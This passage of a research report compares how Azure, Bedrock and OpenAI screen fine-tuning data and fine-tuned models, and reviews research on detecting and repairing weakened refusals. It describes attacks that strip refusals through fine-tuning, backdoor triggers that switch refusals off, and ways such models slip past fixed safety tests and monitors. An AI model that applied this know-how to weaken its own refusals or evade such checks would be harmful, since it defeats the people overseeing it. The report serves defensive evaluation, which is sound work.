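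There is less evidence about reinforcement fine-tuning. Microsoft's announcement *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (NandiniMuralidharan, 2025) said that customers could now pause jobs on ordinary models, which they could previously do only on reasoning models. It also said that a paused job's checkpoint undergoes a safety evaluation before it becomes deployable. Foundry offers only reinforcement fine-tuning for its reasoning models, so paused jobs on those models apparently undergo the evaluation too. This route to deployment is fairly common, because Foundry automatically pauses every reinforcement job when its cost reaches $5,000, and the customer may then deploy the latest checkpoint.

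The data check is less effective for a reinforcement job, because the scoring rule may be harmful even when the prompts are harmless. Microsoft does examine the scoring rule, or grader, but for reasons other than harm. NandiniMuralidharan describes one function that confirms the grader's configuration is valid and another that runs it on sample answers. According to Microsoft's guide to the method, a grader written in Python cannot access the network and is limited to two gigabytes of memory and two minutes of running time. These limits protect the platform's machines and keep jobs from stalling, but they would not stop the bank's grader from deducting points whenever the model refused a request.

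Foundry also runs "automatic evaluations" during reinforcement training, but these measure progress on the task using the customer's own validation data. A fine-tuned model that had learned never to refuse could score well on them. The model check is therefore the only stated safeguard likely to detect a harmful grader before deployment.

It is also unclear whether Microsoft tests every checkpoint that a customer can deploy. The bank can deploy any of the last three from a finished job, but Microsoft says that it tests "the resulting model", which could mean only the final one. That would matter because Vishnubhotla and colleagues often found more harmful answers after the first one or two passes through the training data than at the end. Customers can also copy a checkpoint to another region or subscription within the same organisation and deploy it there. Microsoft's instructions for copying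 do not include a second safety test.

The largest gap in the documentation concerns Foundry's four open-weight models. Customers cannot pause jobs on these models, so the evidence from paused jobs does not apply. Customers can train them only in the new Foundry interface, whereas Microsoft describes its checks in the documentation for the classic one. Microsoft may well test the fine-tuned versions anyway, but the bank could not infer this from the documentation. One of the four, Llama 3.3 70B, was among the worst affected models in the experiments by Domingues and colleagues. A customer who picks it should ask Microsoft whether it tests the fine-tuned versions, and should run its own safety test whatever the answer.

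### Tests and classifiers on Bedrock

Both of Amazon's statements appear in the 23 April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. In one, AWS warns that it may charge customers for failed fine-tuning jobs if its automated tests find that the model's responses conflict with the model developer's licence terms and policies. So AWS has some form of model check, and a bad result can make a job fail. AWS doesn't list the categories or models, or give a threshold.

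This test uses the developer's terms as its standard, so the standard could vary between base models. In April, customers could still start fine-tuning jobs on Llama 3.1 and 3.3, which have a detailed acceptable use policy. The two partner models that remain, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B, have permissive licences that restrict very little, so it is unclear what AWS would test their derivatives for.

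Because Amazon charges for failed jobs, repeated attempts are more expensive than on Azure, which would discourage a customer from retrying until a weakened model passed. Honest customers also pay when their jobs are wrongly rejected.

AWS also says it may run classifiers on requests to models in use, and on their answers, to detect harmful content such as incitement to violence. This may include models that customers fine-tuned on Bedrock. The classifiers assign a type of harm and a confidence level, and AWS looks for recurring patterns. According to the April version of this statement, the process was automated, with no human review, and Bedrock stored neither requests nor answers.

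These classifiers mainly flag suspected misuse rather than block it. AWS describes immediate blocking only for images that appear to show child sexual abuse. For other suspected violations, it may email the customer to ask how they use Bedrock, and may suspend the account if the customer does not reply or will not comply. If the bank's assistant wrote a scam letter for a user, the user would have the letter before anyone at the bank read that email. AWS may also share anonymised classifier results with the developer, so OpenAI could perhaps learn that gpt-oss models were being flagged more often, but would not see the conversations.

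AWS added the sentence on fine-tuned models fairly recently. A copy of its text from August 2024 mentions classifiers on Amazon's own Titan models and on third-party models but does not mention fine-tuning. AWS may have extended its monitoring after that date or merely described it more fully.

The version for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers, contains neither statement in its 17 October 2026 or 4 November text. Instead, it sets out retention rules for particular models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days, but it exempts gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with some exceptions, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag.

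The differences between the April and October versions don't show that Amazon stopped testing derivatives. The April version is for the main AWS cloud, while the October version is for Europe, and AWS warns at the top of the European text that services may differ by region. Bedrock customers fine-tune partner models in Oregon, so the April version is more relevant.

Amazon makes a similar promise about some models outside Bedrock. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automatic classifiers for customised versions of Amazon's own Nova models. It does not cover the partner models that customers can train in SageMaker AI.

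### Imported models and Guardrails

A customer who imports a model into Bedrock skips the fine-tuning job, which is when AWS describes testing the model's responses. AWS's statement on classifiers covers first-party and third-party models and mentions those fine-tuned with Bedrock's own tools. An imported model doesn't obviously belong to any of these groups. The bank should probably assume that Amazon hasn't tested the imported model for refusals.

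Security companies leave the vetting to the customer. For example, detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Untrusted Model Imported or Marketplace Endpoint Registered*, a rule from the company Elastic that raises an alarm when someone imports a model, advises customers to inspect the model for backdoors, accept files only from storage they control, and keep their applications from using the model until they have established where it came from. This is sensible advice against an intruder who swaps in a tampered model. Following it would not reveal that the bank's own training had weakened the refusals, because the model's origin would be legitimate.

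Bedrock's Guardrails are content filters that customers can set up, and AWS's security blog presents extra safety systems of this kind as something customers can add. Another Elastic rule, detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User*, detects repeated Bedrock calls that bypass Guardrails, which implies that such calls are possible. The bank would have to switch Guardrails on in Bedrock, whereas Azure's content filter is on by default unless the bank changes it.

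### Anthropic's statement on Claude 3 Haiku

The strongest public claim about the safety of fine-tuned models on Bedrock came from a model developer, Anthropic. In *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (July 2024), it said that its fine-tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". Anthropic did not describe the technique or give refusal rates for fine-tuned models.

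The measurements it did report were of usefulness. After Anthropic trained Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums, the share of comments that the model classified correctly rose from 81.5 to 99.6 per cent, and each query took 85 per cent fewer tokens. SK Telecom, a South Korean operator, reported a 73 per cent increase in positive feedback on its agents' responses. A model can become better at recognising insults and threats in other people's text while refusing fewer harmful requests itself, so the moderation result is not evidence of safety.

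The deliberate attack in *No, of Course I Can!* later provided outside evidence against the claim by overcoming most of Haiku's refusals on AWS. Anthropic's technique may still have protected ordinary customers who were not trying to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic did not distinguish between deliberate attacks and ordinary fine-tuning in its announcement, or offer a way to check how well the technique worked in either case.

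### OpenAI's own service

OpenAI makes the broadest commitment. As of June 2026, it says in *Safety checks* that it runs safety checks on its models, including all fine-tuned ones. Like Microsoft, it inspects the training data and then the fine-tuned model.

A customer posted the log of a GPT-4.1-mini fine-tuning job on OpenAI's developer forum, under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds, trained for about 47 minutes, and created the fine-tuned model. It then began testing the model against its usage policies. The name of one test, "refusals_v3", suggests that it measures whether the model still refuses. This test hit an internal error, and the job failed after the third attempt. This is frustrating for the customer but the safer default, because no model got through without a completed test.

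OpenAI's data check appears to consider the file as a whole. In the forum post *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer quotes a rejection message with two possible grounds: too many examples violate OpenAI's policies, or the file tries to produce a model whose answers would. A line-by-line search could miss the latter. This may be why the customer found nothing with OpenAI's public moderation tool, at the same strict setting that Cohen used. The same file had also trained GPT-3.5 without trouble, so OpenAI seems to apply stricter rules to newer models. (The evidence for all of this is one customer's account of data that nobody else has seen.)

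Safety test results can also change over time. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a customer who trained GPT-4.1-mini to plan data analyses. An earlier version of the model had passed OpenAI's test, but a new version trained with the same data, settings and random seed failed. According to a reply, OpenAI then rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests the test was at fault. Customers of any platform with a hidden threshold face this risk, since they cannot tell whether their model or the test has changed.

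For models in use, OpenAI has separate classifiers that sort requests to GPT-5 and its successors by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It can also block a single end user if the organisation supplies an identifier for each one. Life science researchers can apply for less restricted access.

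### Chemical, biological and cyber misuse

Microsoft and Amazon do not list chemical, biological or cyber misuse as a category in any of the checks they describe for derivatives. On Azure, a question about making a nerve agent might count as violence, but a dry question about growing a pathogen or a request for malware probably would not. Azure's default content filter adds categories for copyrighted material and for prompts that try to override instructions, but none for these dangers. AWS's term "harmful content" is too vague to tell whether it covers them. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit help with weapons and malware, so its model check may include such requests.

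The specialised protections are mostly on models that customers can't fine-tune. According to AWS's *model card anthropic claude fable 5*, Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that block dangerous material on cybersecurity and biology, but Bedrock does not offer the model for fine-tuning. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5 look for risky activity in biology and chemistry, but OpenAI's own service offers only older models for fine-tuning. These are the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. Foundry, however, allows reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation. Microsoft's guide describes no biology or chemistry check for it, though invited customers may face conditions the guide doesn't mention.

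Microsoft also publishes leaderboards in Foundry that use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark to score models on their knowledge of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security. A higher score means more dangerous knowledge. The scores help customers choose a base model, but they don't cover fine-tuned versions. They are still useful to the bank, because fine-tuning on customer questions is unlikely to remove what a model knows about pathogens. A high score indicates that more harm could follow if the model stopped refusing dangerous requests.

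### The stated checks compared

The table lists the three companies' main checks, as described in their documents and in customers' job messages. "Not stated" means only that the information is not in those documents; the company may well have an internal rule.

| Stage | Categories | Threshold | Models covered | Consequence | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure: training data | Violence, sexual content, hate, self-harm | Fixed severity; customers cannot change it | GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini named; newer OpenAI models likely; open-weight models not stated | Job fails, no charge | Categories, but not the severity limit |
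| Azure: derivative before deployment | Same four | Fixed rate; customers cannot change it | Same three named; other OpenAI models implied, including reinforcement jobs; open-weight models not stated | No deployment, no charge | Categories and method in outline; no scores or limits |
| Azure: content filter in use | Same four, plus copyrighted material and prompt attacks | Configurable | Azure OpenAI models | Azure blocks the request or answer | Categories and severity levels |
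| Bedrock: automated tests of fine-tuning jobs | Conflict with the developer's terms and policies | Not stated | Partner models; no list | Job fails; customer may pay | One sentence |
| Bedrock: classifiers in use | Harmful content, such as incitement to violence | Not stated | May include derivatives made on Bedrock; imported models not stated | AWS may question the customer or suspend access | Process in outline |
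| Bedrock: Guardrails | Customer's choice | Customer's choice | Calls to which the customer applies them | Depends on the customer's settings | Set-up instructions |
| OpenAI: training data | Breaches of usage policies | "Too many" bad examples, or a file that teaches bad answers | Fine-tunable models; newer ones seem to face stricter rules | Job fails | General reason in the rejection message |
| OpenAI: derivative | Breaches of usage policies, including a test named for refusals | Not shown in the job log | All fine-tuned models | Job fails | Test name and progress in the job log |
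| OpenAI: request classifiers | Biology and chemistry | Repeated high-risk requests | GPT-5 and later | Warning, then loss of access | Process in outline |

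## Tests of whether checks can catch a weakened model

Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI do not publish how often their checks catch a weakened model or wrongly block one whose safeguards are intact. The best evidence comes from researchers who built their own checks and measured both kinds of error.

### What toxicity filters miss

A data check like Azure's searches for harmful text, so it misses ordinary examples that erode refusals but contain no such text. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran OpenAI's public moderation tool on the training files for eight deliberate attacks. It flagged no lines in most of the files, but it flagged 10.75 per cent of HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary questions and answers. The lines it flagged there included a musing on why people fear death.

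Screening training examples one at a time also has proven limits, because a file can do harm even when each example in it is harmless on its own.

### DataShield

A platform could instead check how each training example would affect the model. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranks examples by how strongly each would push a model towards complying with harmful requests. It first runs 100 harmful requests through the base model, each once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. The model's average internal state during the harmful answers, minus its average during the refusals, gives a "compliance direction" v. *DataShield* measures this at the layer where the two kinds of answer separate most clearly, which was layer 14 in two Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B.

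Each of the customer's examples then gets a score,

score = (h(wanted answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v,

where h is the average internal state over an answer. A high score means that the wanted answer lies further along the compliance direction than what the model would have written itself. Generating the model's own answer to every question would be slow, so the team substitutes the internal state at the last token of the question.

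The high-scoring examples look innocent. One from Dolly is a long, heartfelt answer about being a parent, while a low-scoring one states that cats do not have wings. Brainstorming, open questions and long answers tended to score high, and classifying text or extracting facts from a passage tended to score low.

The ranking predicted the damage well. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11 per cent of DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests. The rate rose to 84.8 per cent after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples and to 21.5 per cent after training on 1,000 random ones. It fell to 3.3 per cent after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones.

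Llama Guard did better than one might expect when the team used its probabilities to rank examples. With Llama 3 8B, the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated most likely to be unsafe led to a rate of 82.5 per cent, close to the 91 per cent for DataShield's selection. But the 1,000 that Llama Guard rated safest still led to 66.8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for those that DataShield rated safest. A toxicity classifier may help to find some of the worst examples, but a low toxicity score does not mean that a file is safe.

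A more practical test is whether removing risky examples protects the model. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset, dropped the riskiest 20 per cent and trained models on the rest. The table shows the share of DirectHarm4 requests that each model answered harmfully.

| Base model | Data | Before training | All 10,000 examples | Riskiest 2,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
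| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Filtering the training data made the fine-tuned model safer in every case, but never as safe as the original. Models trained on filtered Dolly data still answered about half of the harmful requests, so a customer who filtered the data and skipped the safety test would be misled about how safe the model was.

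DataShield needs little computing time. It scored 10,000 Alpaca examples in half an hour on one Nvidia L40 processor, compared with 3.5 hours for the gradient method of He and colleagues. The loss of useful data may matter more. The bank's assistant has to answer open questions, sometimes at length, and DataShield tends to remove examples of that kind. Zhang and colleagues did not test how well the filtered models still did their intended job, so it is unknown how much performance is lost in exchange for the added safety.

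DataShield's lead over rival methods is also less certain than its before-and-after results. For one rival, SEAL, the paper gives identical rates for the most and the least risky examples in all six Llama 3 results, which looks like a copying error.

### Scoring examples by their effect on the weights

A method from May 2026 works with changes to the weights instead of internal states. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, first make two reference models. They train one on 3,000 unsafe examples and the other on about 10,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The differences from the base model's weights give a danger direction D and a safety direction S. For each customer example z, they calculate the change ΔW that a single training step would make to each weight matrix m, and add up

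risk(z) = Σ_m [ cos(ΔW_m, D_m) − cos(ΔW_m, S_m) ].

The cosine compares the direction of two changes and ignores their size. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. Ignoring size matters because short answers produce large training steps whether or not the answers are dangerous. Without this correction for size, the ranking lost most of its predictive value.

The team tested the scores by training separate models on five sets of 1,000 examples, ranked from riskiest to safest. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the rates of harmful answers were 71.3, 29.5, 10.2, 7.3 and 2.6 per cent, in that order. The rate fell at every step in 10 of 12 settings, which no rival method managed in more than one of six. However, a simpler alternative, an existing model that scores the safety of text, separated the riskiest and safest sets nearly as well, with an average gap of 43.8 points compared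 with 49.9 for the new method.

Scores from a small model also worked for larger ones. When the team ranked examples with Qwen3-8B and trained Qwen3-32B on them, the rate was still 28.9 per cent for the riskiest set and 2 per cent for the safest. A platform could therefore save money by scoring a customer's file on a small model, at least when both models belong to the same family.

The figure of 10 out of 12 probably slightly overstates how well the method would work for a platform. The scores depend on the weights from which the team calculates the training step, and a rule ranks the possible starting points. In three settings the team passed over the top-ranked starting point because its scores failed to predict the damage consistently. A platform screening a new file could not do this, because it would not yet know the damage. Wang and colleagues also report no running time and did not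 try removing the risky examples. Their method needs a gradient for every example, as do the slower methods in the DataShield comparison, so it is unlikely to be as fast as DataShield.

Both methods need access to the model's weights or internal states. A platform that hosts the model has this access, but the bank fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini does not.

### Auditors that read the file and question the model

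Checking the model can catch damage that a check of the training data missed, if the check includes the right questions. Egler and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, to check fine-tuned models. The agent could read the training file, get summaries of it, question the base model and the fine-tuned model side by side, run a test of 330 harmful requests and write short programs. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

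The team fine-tuned 13 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Eight came from deliberate attacks and five from harmless data, such as Alpaca and texts in Kashmiri. The agent audited each version 20 times. The table shows the share of attack-model audits that scored above the alarm threshold at three false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could do | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
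|---|---|---|---|
| Run the fixed test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Use all its tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Read the data and question the models; one audit | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Read the data and question the models; ten audits and a final review | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The fixed test is probably the nearest equivalent to a platform's model check, and it did poorly. Several attack models behaved well unless a request resembled their training data, so the auditor had to read the training file to choose its test requests. Repeated tests of the same fine-tuned model can also give different results, and Fraser and colleagues found that these differences were generally larger than for base models.

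An audit in which the agent could read the data and query the models took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning job cost $120 on average, so cost is no great obstacle to auditing every job. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

The false-alarm rates are much less reliable than the detection rates. They come from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so "1 per cent" means a single false alarm. Even if 100 independent audits produced no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. These audits were not independent, because each model was audited 20 times, so the uncertainty is larger.

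Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Egler and colleagues counted it as harmless because nobody had meant to damage it. That definition is reasonable for catching attackers, but the bank would want to know if its own honest training had weakened its model in the same way. The team names this subtle, unintended weakening as a remaining challenge.

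All eight attack models had passed OpenAI's checks at the time, since the team was able to use them. OpenAI's checks could therefore miss serious damage. The results can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because the study included only attacks that had passed the checks.

### Signals inside the model

Other researchers look for damage in a derivative's internal states, which might reveal a problem before the answers do. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) gives the base model and the derivative the same prompts, subtracts one model's internal state from the other's, filters out changes in style and uses the size of what remains as a score. When 1 per cent of the training data was harmful medical advice, the scores almost perfectly separated damaged versions of a small Qwen model from clean ones. A test of the models' written answers found nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5 per cent.

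That test used only 30 prompts, which is partly why it found so little. A model that answers harmfully 3 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of giving no harmful answer in 30 attempts. Parekh's models had only about 0.5 to 2 billion weights, fewer than any of the open-weight models on Foundry's managed list. The method also needs a clean derivative for comparison, which a platform would not normally have for a new customer's task.

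In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tested larger models, with 7 to 9 billion weights. They tracked how a model's internal state moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, while it responded to 115 neutral prompts. A statistical model used this movement to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate was above 6 per cent. Across 468 checkpoints, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous ones (about four) and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the safe ones (about five).

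These error rates are far lower than the auditor's, but the task was easier. The monitor had to detect only one kind of damage, emergent misalignment, and the team had calibrated it on runs with each base model. Only one of the three test datasets proved harmless, so the experiment covered little of the variety in honest customers' data. In another experiment, with matched good and bad answers, harmless training also changed the internal state a lot, although the pattern across the seven directions still distinguished it from dangerous training. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using the monitor to decide when to run a fuller test, which seems the right use for it.

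*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) used a better sample of harmless derivatives, 48 Llama 3.1 8B models trained on different clean tasks. Its method looks for biased habits that a model picked up in training. In each of three runs, it wrongly flagged one or two of the 48 models (2 to 4 per cent), for a total of four false alarms. Three of the four came from the same model, which had learned to use the word "record" in nearly every answer to one kind of task. The method could not distinguish this habit from a planted bias without knowing what the customer had trained the model to do. A bank's assistant that always mentions the nearest branch might set off a similar false alarm.

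A platform can also monitor requests after deployment. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compare the derivative's weights with the base model's to find the main directions in which training changed the model. They then flag requests that activate these directions unusually strongly. This caught 93 to 100 per cent of requests containing a hidden trigger that switches off refusals, with false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary requests. The method would be less useful for the bank if honest training had weakened refusals generally, because no unusual trigger would distinguish the harmful requests.

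### Ten thousand fine-tuning jobs

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but honest customers probably far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 jobs and 1 per cent of them are harmful, which makes 100 harmful jobs and 9,900 honest ones. If π is the harmful share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of blocked jobs that are really harmful is

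πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table keeps detection at 56 per cent, about what the auditor achieved with all its tools, and varies the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful jobs blocked | Honest customers blocked | Honest share of all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 56 | 10 | 15% |
| 1% | 56 | 99 | 64% |
| 2% | 56 | 198 | 78% |
| 5% | 56 | 495 | 90% |
| 10% | 56 | 990 | 95% |

At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, nearly two in three blocked customers have done nothing wrong, and 44 harmful jobs still get through. A stricter policy that raised the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent increased the auditor's detection rate only from 56.2 to 60.1 per cent. In this example, that change would lead the platform to catch four more harmful jobs and block 396 more honest customers.

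The harmful share is an assumption. If it were 0.1 per cent, a check with 1 per cent false alarms would block about six harmful jobs for every 100 honest ones. But if the aim is to find every fine-tuned model with weakened refusals, whatever the customer's intentions, the share could be far above 1 per cent and most alarms could be justified.

These numbers are a reason not to block automatically on a single alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the platform would have 155 flagged jobs, few enough for staff to review by hand. Repeating the audit would help less than it seems, because false alarms tend to recur on the same model, as they did with the one that kept writing "record". For an honest customer whose model no longer refuses some harmful requests, the test results would also be more useful than a rejection, because they would show what to fix.

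### Complaints from developers

Developers' public complaints are weak evidence that false alarms happen on commercial platforms. In the clearest case, Azure rejected classifier data as violent, even though Ayala's organisation had permission to change its content filters. The data did contain violent text, so the filter worked as designed. If Azure made a mistake, it was to apply the same limit to a classifier as to a chatbot. Ayala's post received no public answer, so it is unclear whether Microsoft found a way round the problem.

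The disagreement Cohen reported between Azure's check and OpenAI's moderation tool is weaker evidence than it first appears. Cohen's script defines a very strict threshold of 0.001 but never applies it, so it removed only what OpenAI's tool flagged by its ordinary standard. The data included film and television scenes, which may well have contained violence. Cohen's complaint that Azure did not identify the lines at fault is more convincing, because this left no practical way to correct the file.

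The OpenAI customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* came closer to a controlled test, because the model that failed had the same data, settings and random seed as one that had passed. Forum advice to retry rejected jobs after a day or two also suggests a fault in the safety evaluation, but one customer's experience isn't enough to tell how many others the fault affected.

Forum posts cannot establish a false-alarm rate, because nobody knows how many jobs passed without trouble. Readers usually cannot inspect the data or the rejected model, so they have to take the customer's word that both were harmless. The posts also reveal almost nothing about weakened models that pass the checks, because those customers have no reason to complain and may never find out that their model was weakened.

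### Figures that would allow a judgement

To judge each check, outsiders would need figures that the platforms don't publish: how many jobs it examined, how many it blocked in each category, and how many of those blocks staff later overturned. A high block rate alone would mean little, since it could result from many harmful files or an inaccurate filter. Outsiders would also need the thresholds and the number of test conversations to work out how often chance decides the result.

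*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a checklist for the documents that accompany open-weight models, which would suit platforms too. The checklist includes the size of the test set, the date, whether a person or a language model judged the answers, and how the changed model compares with its base. That comparison would be the most useful item for the bank, because Azure tells a customer only whether the changed model passed.

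Researchers could measure some of this from outside by submitting harmless jobs and counting rejections. To estimate a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent to within half a point either way, they would need

n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,520 jobs.

This would cost about $180,000 for one platform at the $120 that Egler and colleagues paid on average, and the result would apply only to the kinds of data the researchers chose. To measure the damage that checks miss, researchers would also have to submit harmful jobs, which could get their accounts suspended unless the platform agreed beforehand.

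Platforms have a fair reason to keep their test questions private, because a malicious customer could train a model to pass them. That reason does not apply to block rates or the number of successful appeals. A platform could also show the questions to an independent tester under a confidentiality agreement, and let the tester submit a mix of sound and weakened models without saying which are which.

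## Trials of methods that keep or restore refusals

A platform could try to prevent fine-tuning from weakening a model's safeguards, or repair them afterwards, instead of only choosing whether to deploy or reject the weakened model. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods. Each usually works well in the paper that introduces it, but comparisons by other teams show weaker results.

### Hardening the base model in advance

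A developer can protect refusals before any customer uploads a file. One method, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that refusals better survive later changes. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines it with a second method that reduces the influence of harmful gradients on the weights. Neither method requires access to customer data or changes how the fine-tuning service works.

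A determined attacker can still break the safeguards of hardened models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with built-in defences. They tried 40 settings for each attack and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth. Every model ended above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. These are worst-case results, so a hardened model might still keep more of its refusals than an ordinary one after fine-tuning on the bank's harmless file.

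### Adding refusals to the training file

The simplest remedy during training is to mix in harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on school maths with and without 2,483 such pairs. Adding the pairs lowered the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 from 11 to 0.25 per cent, while maths accuracy fell only from 33.4 to 32.2 per cent.

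The added refusals gave less protection against unfamiliar requests. The team also tested 100 requests that start like a maths problem and end by asking for something harmful, such as a post promoting a drunk-driving contest. The base model answered 4 per cent of them, the maths derivative 22 per cent, and the derivative with added refusals 14 per cent. With only 100 requests, the difference between the two derivatives could be chance, but the one with added refusals still did clearly worse than the base model.

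Safety examples work better when they are chosen to show refusals across many topics. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), the harmfulness score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones, and 1.19 with 150 chosen this way. But *DataRx* (2026) reports that larger shares of safety data usually made models refuse more harmless requests and sometimes raised the attack success rate. Refusing harmless requests makes a model less useful to customers, such as a bank that needs it to explain how card fraud works.

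### Six methods from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of teaching a model new tasks without losing old ones. Alssum and colleagues adapted six of its methods to fine-tuning. Below, L_c is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples, θ is the weights, θ_safe is the weights before the customer's training, and λ and β set the strength of the protection.

- **Dark Experience Replay (DER)** stores harmful requests x with the raw token scores z that the safety-trained model gave. It minimises L_c + λ · mean ‖f_θ(x) − z‖², where f_θ(x) is the current model's scores.
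- **A-GEM** stores refusals and corrects any training step that would make them less likely.
- **Refresh Learning** also replays stored refusals. Before each training step it partly unlearns the customer's data, mostly in weights that matter little for safety, and adds some noise.
- **Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)** minimises L_c + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_safe,i)², where F_i estimates how much weight i matters for safety.
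- **Learning without Forgetting (LwF)** minimises L_c + β · mean ‖h_θ(x) − h_safe(x)‖², where h is the last internal state. It takes the requests x from the customer's own file, so it needs no safety examples.
- **MagMax** compares how far each weight has moved after safety training and after the customer's training, keeps the larger change and rescales it.

A-GEM's correction is easy to follow in the two-weight model used earlier, where the safety gradient g_s was (2, 1). One customer's gradient g_c was (1, −3), which gave an inner product of −1 and cut the refusal probability from 0.80 to 0.72. A-GEM replaces that gradient with

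g_c − (g_c · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s = (1, −3) + (1/5)(2, 1) = (1.4, −2.8).

The inner product with g_s is now 2.8 − 2.8 = 0, so to first order the refusal probability stays at 0.80. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step still lowers the customer's loss by 0.98, compared with 1.00 without the correction. If the customer's gradient were (−2, −1), directly opposed to refusing, the correction would cancel the whole step.

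The main experiment used Llama 2 7B without Meta's safety training. Alssum and colleagues did their own safety training with 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones that looked alarming. They then trained the model with LoRA on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 coding tasks. The methods that replay safety data stored examples equal to 5 per cent of the customer's file. Each cell shows the attack success rate, averaged over three test sets, followed by the task score.

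| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% / 22.0 | 0.2% / 87.3 | 0.0% / 20.1 |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8 | 2.2% / 90.4 | 9.3% / 14.6 |

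The three methods that replay or consult stored refusals did best. DER's loss of 2.8 points in maths is uncertain because the test had only 500 problems, which gives a margin of error of about five points. The 66 per cent figure for ordinary fine-tuning is far above what other teams found after maths training, probably because the team's own safety training was easier to undo than a developer's. The remedies may therefore look more valuable here than they would on a commercial model.

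Alssum and colleagues also made 10 per cent of the training data harmful. On maths, the attack success rate was then 76.7 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6 per cent with A-GEM and 2.3 per cent with DER. With 30 per cent harmful data, DER still held the rate to 4.8 per cent, and 50 stored examples worked nearly as well as 250. However, models trained with DER refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. With LwF the figure was 3 per cent, but its attack success rates with 10 per cent harmful data are identical to those with clean data on all three tasks, which looks like a copying error. With 20 per cent harmful data, its attack success rate was 55.6 per cent.

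### Limiting what training can change

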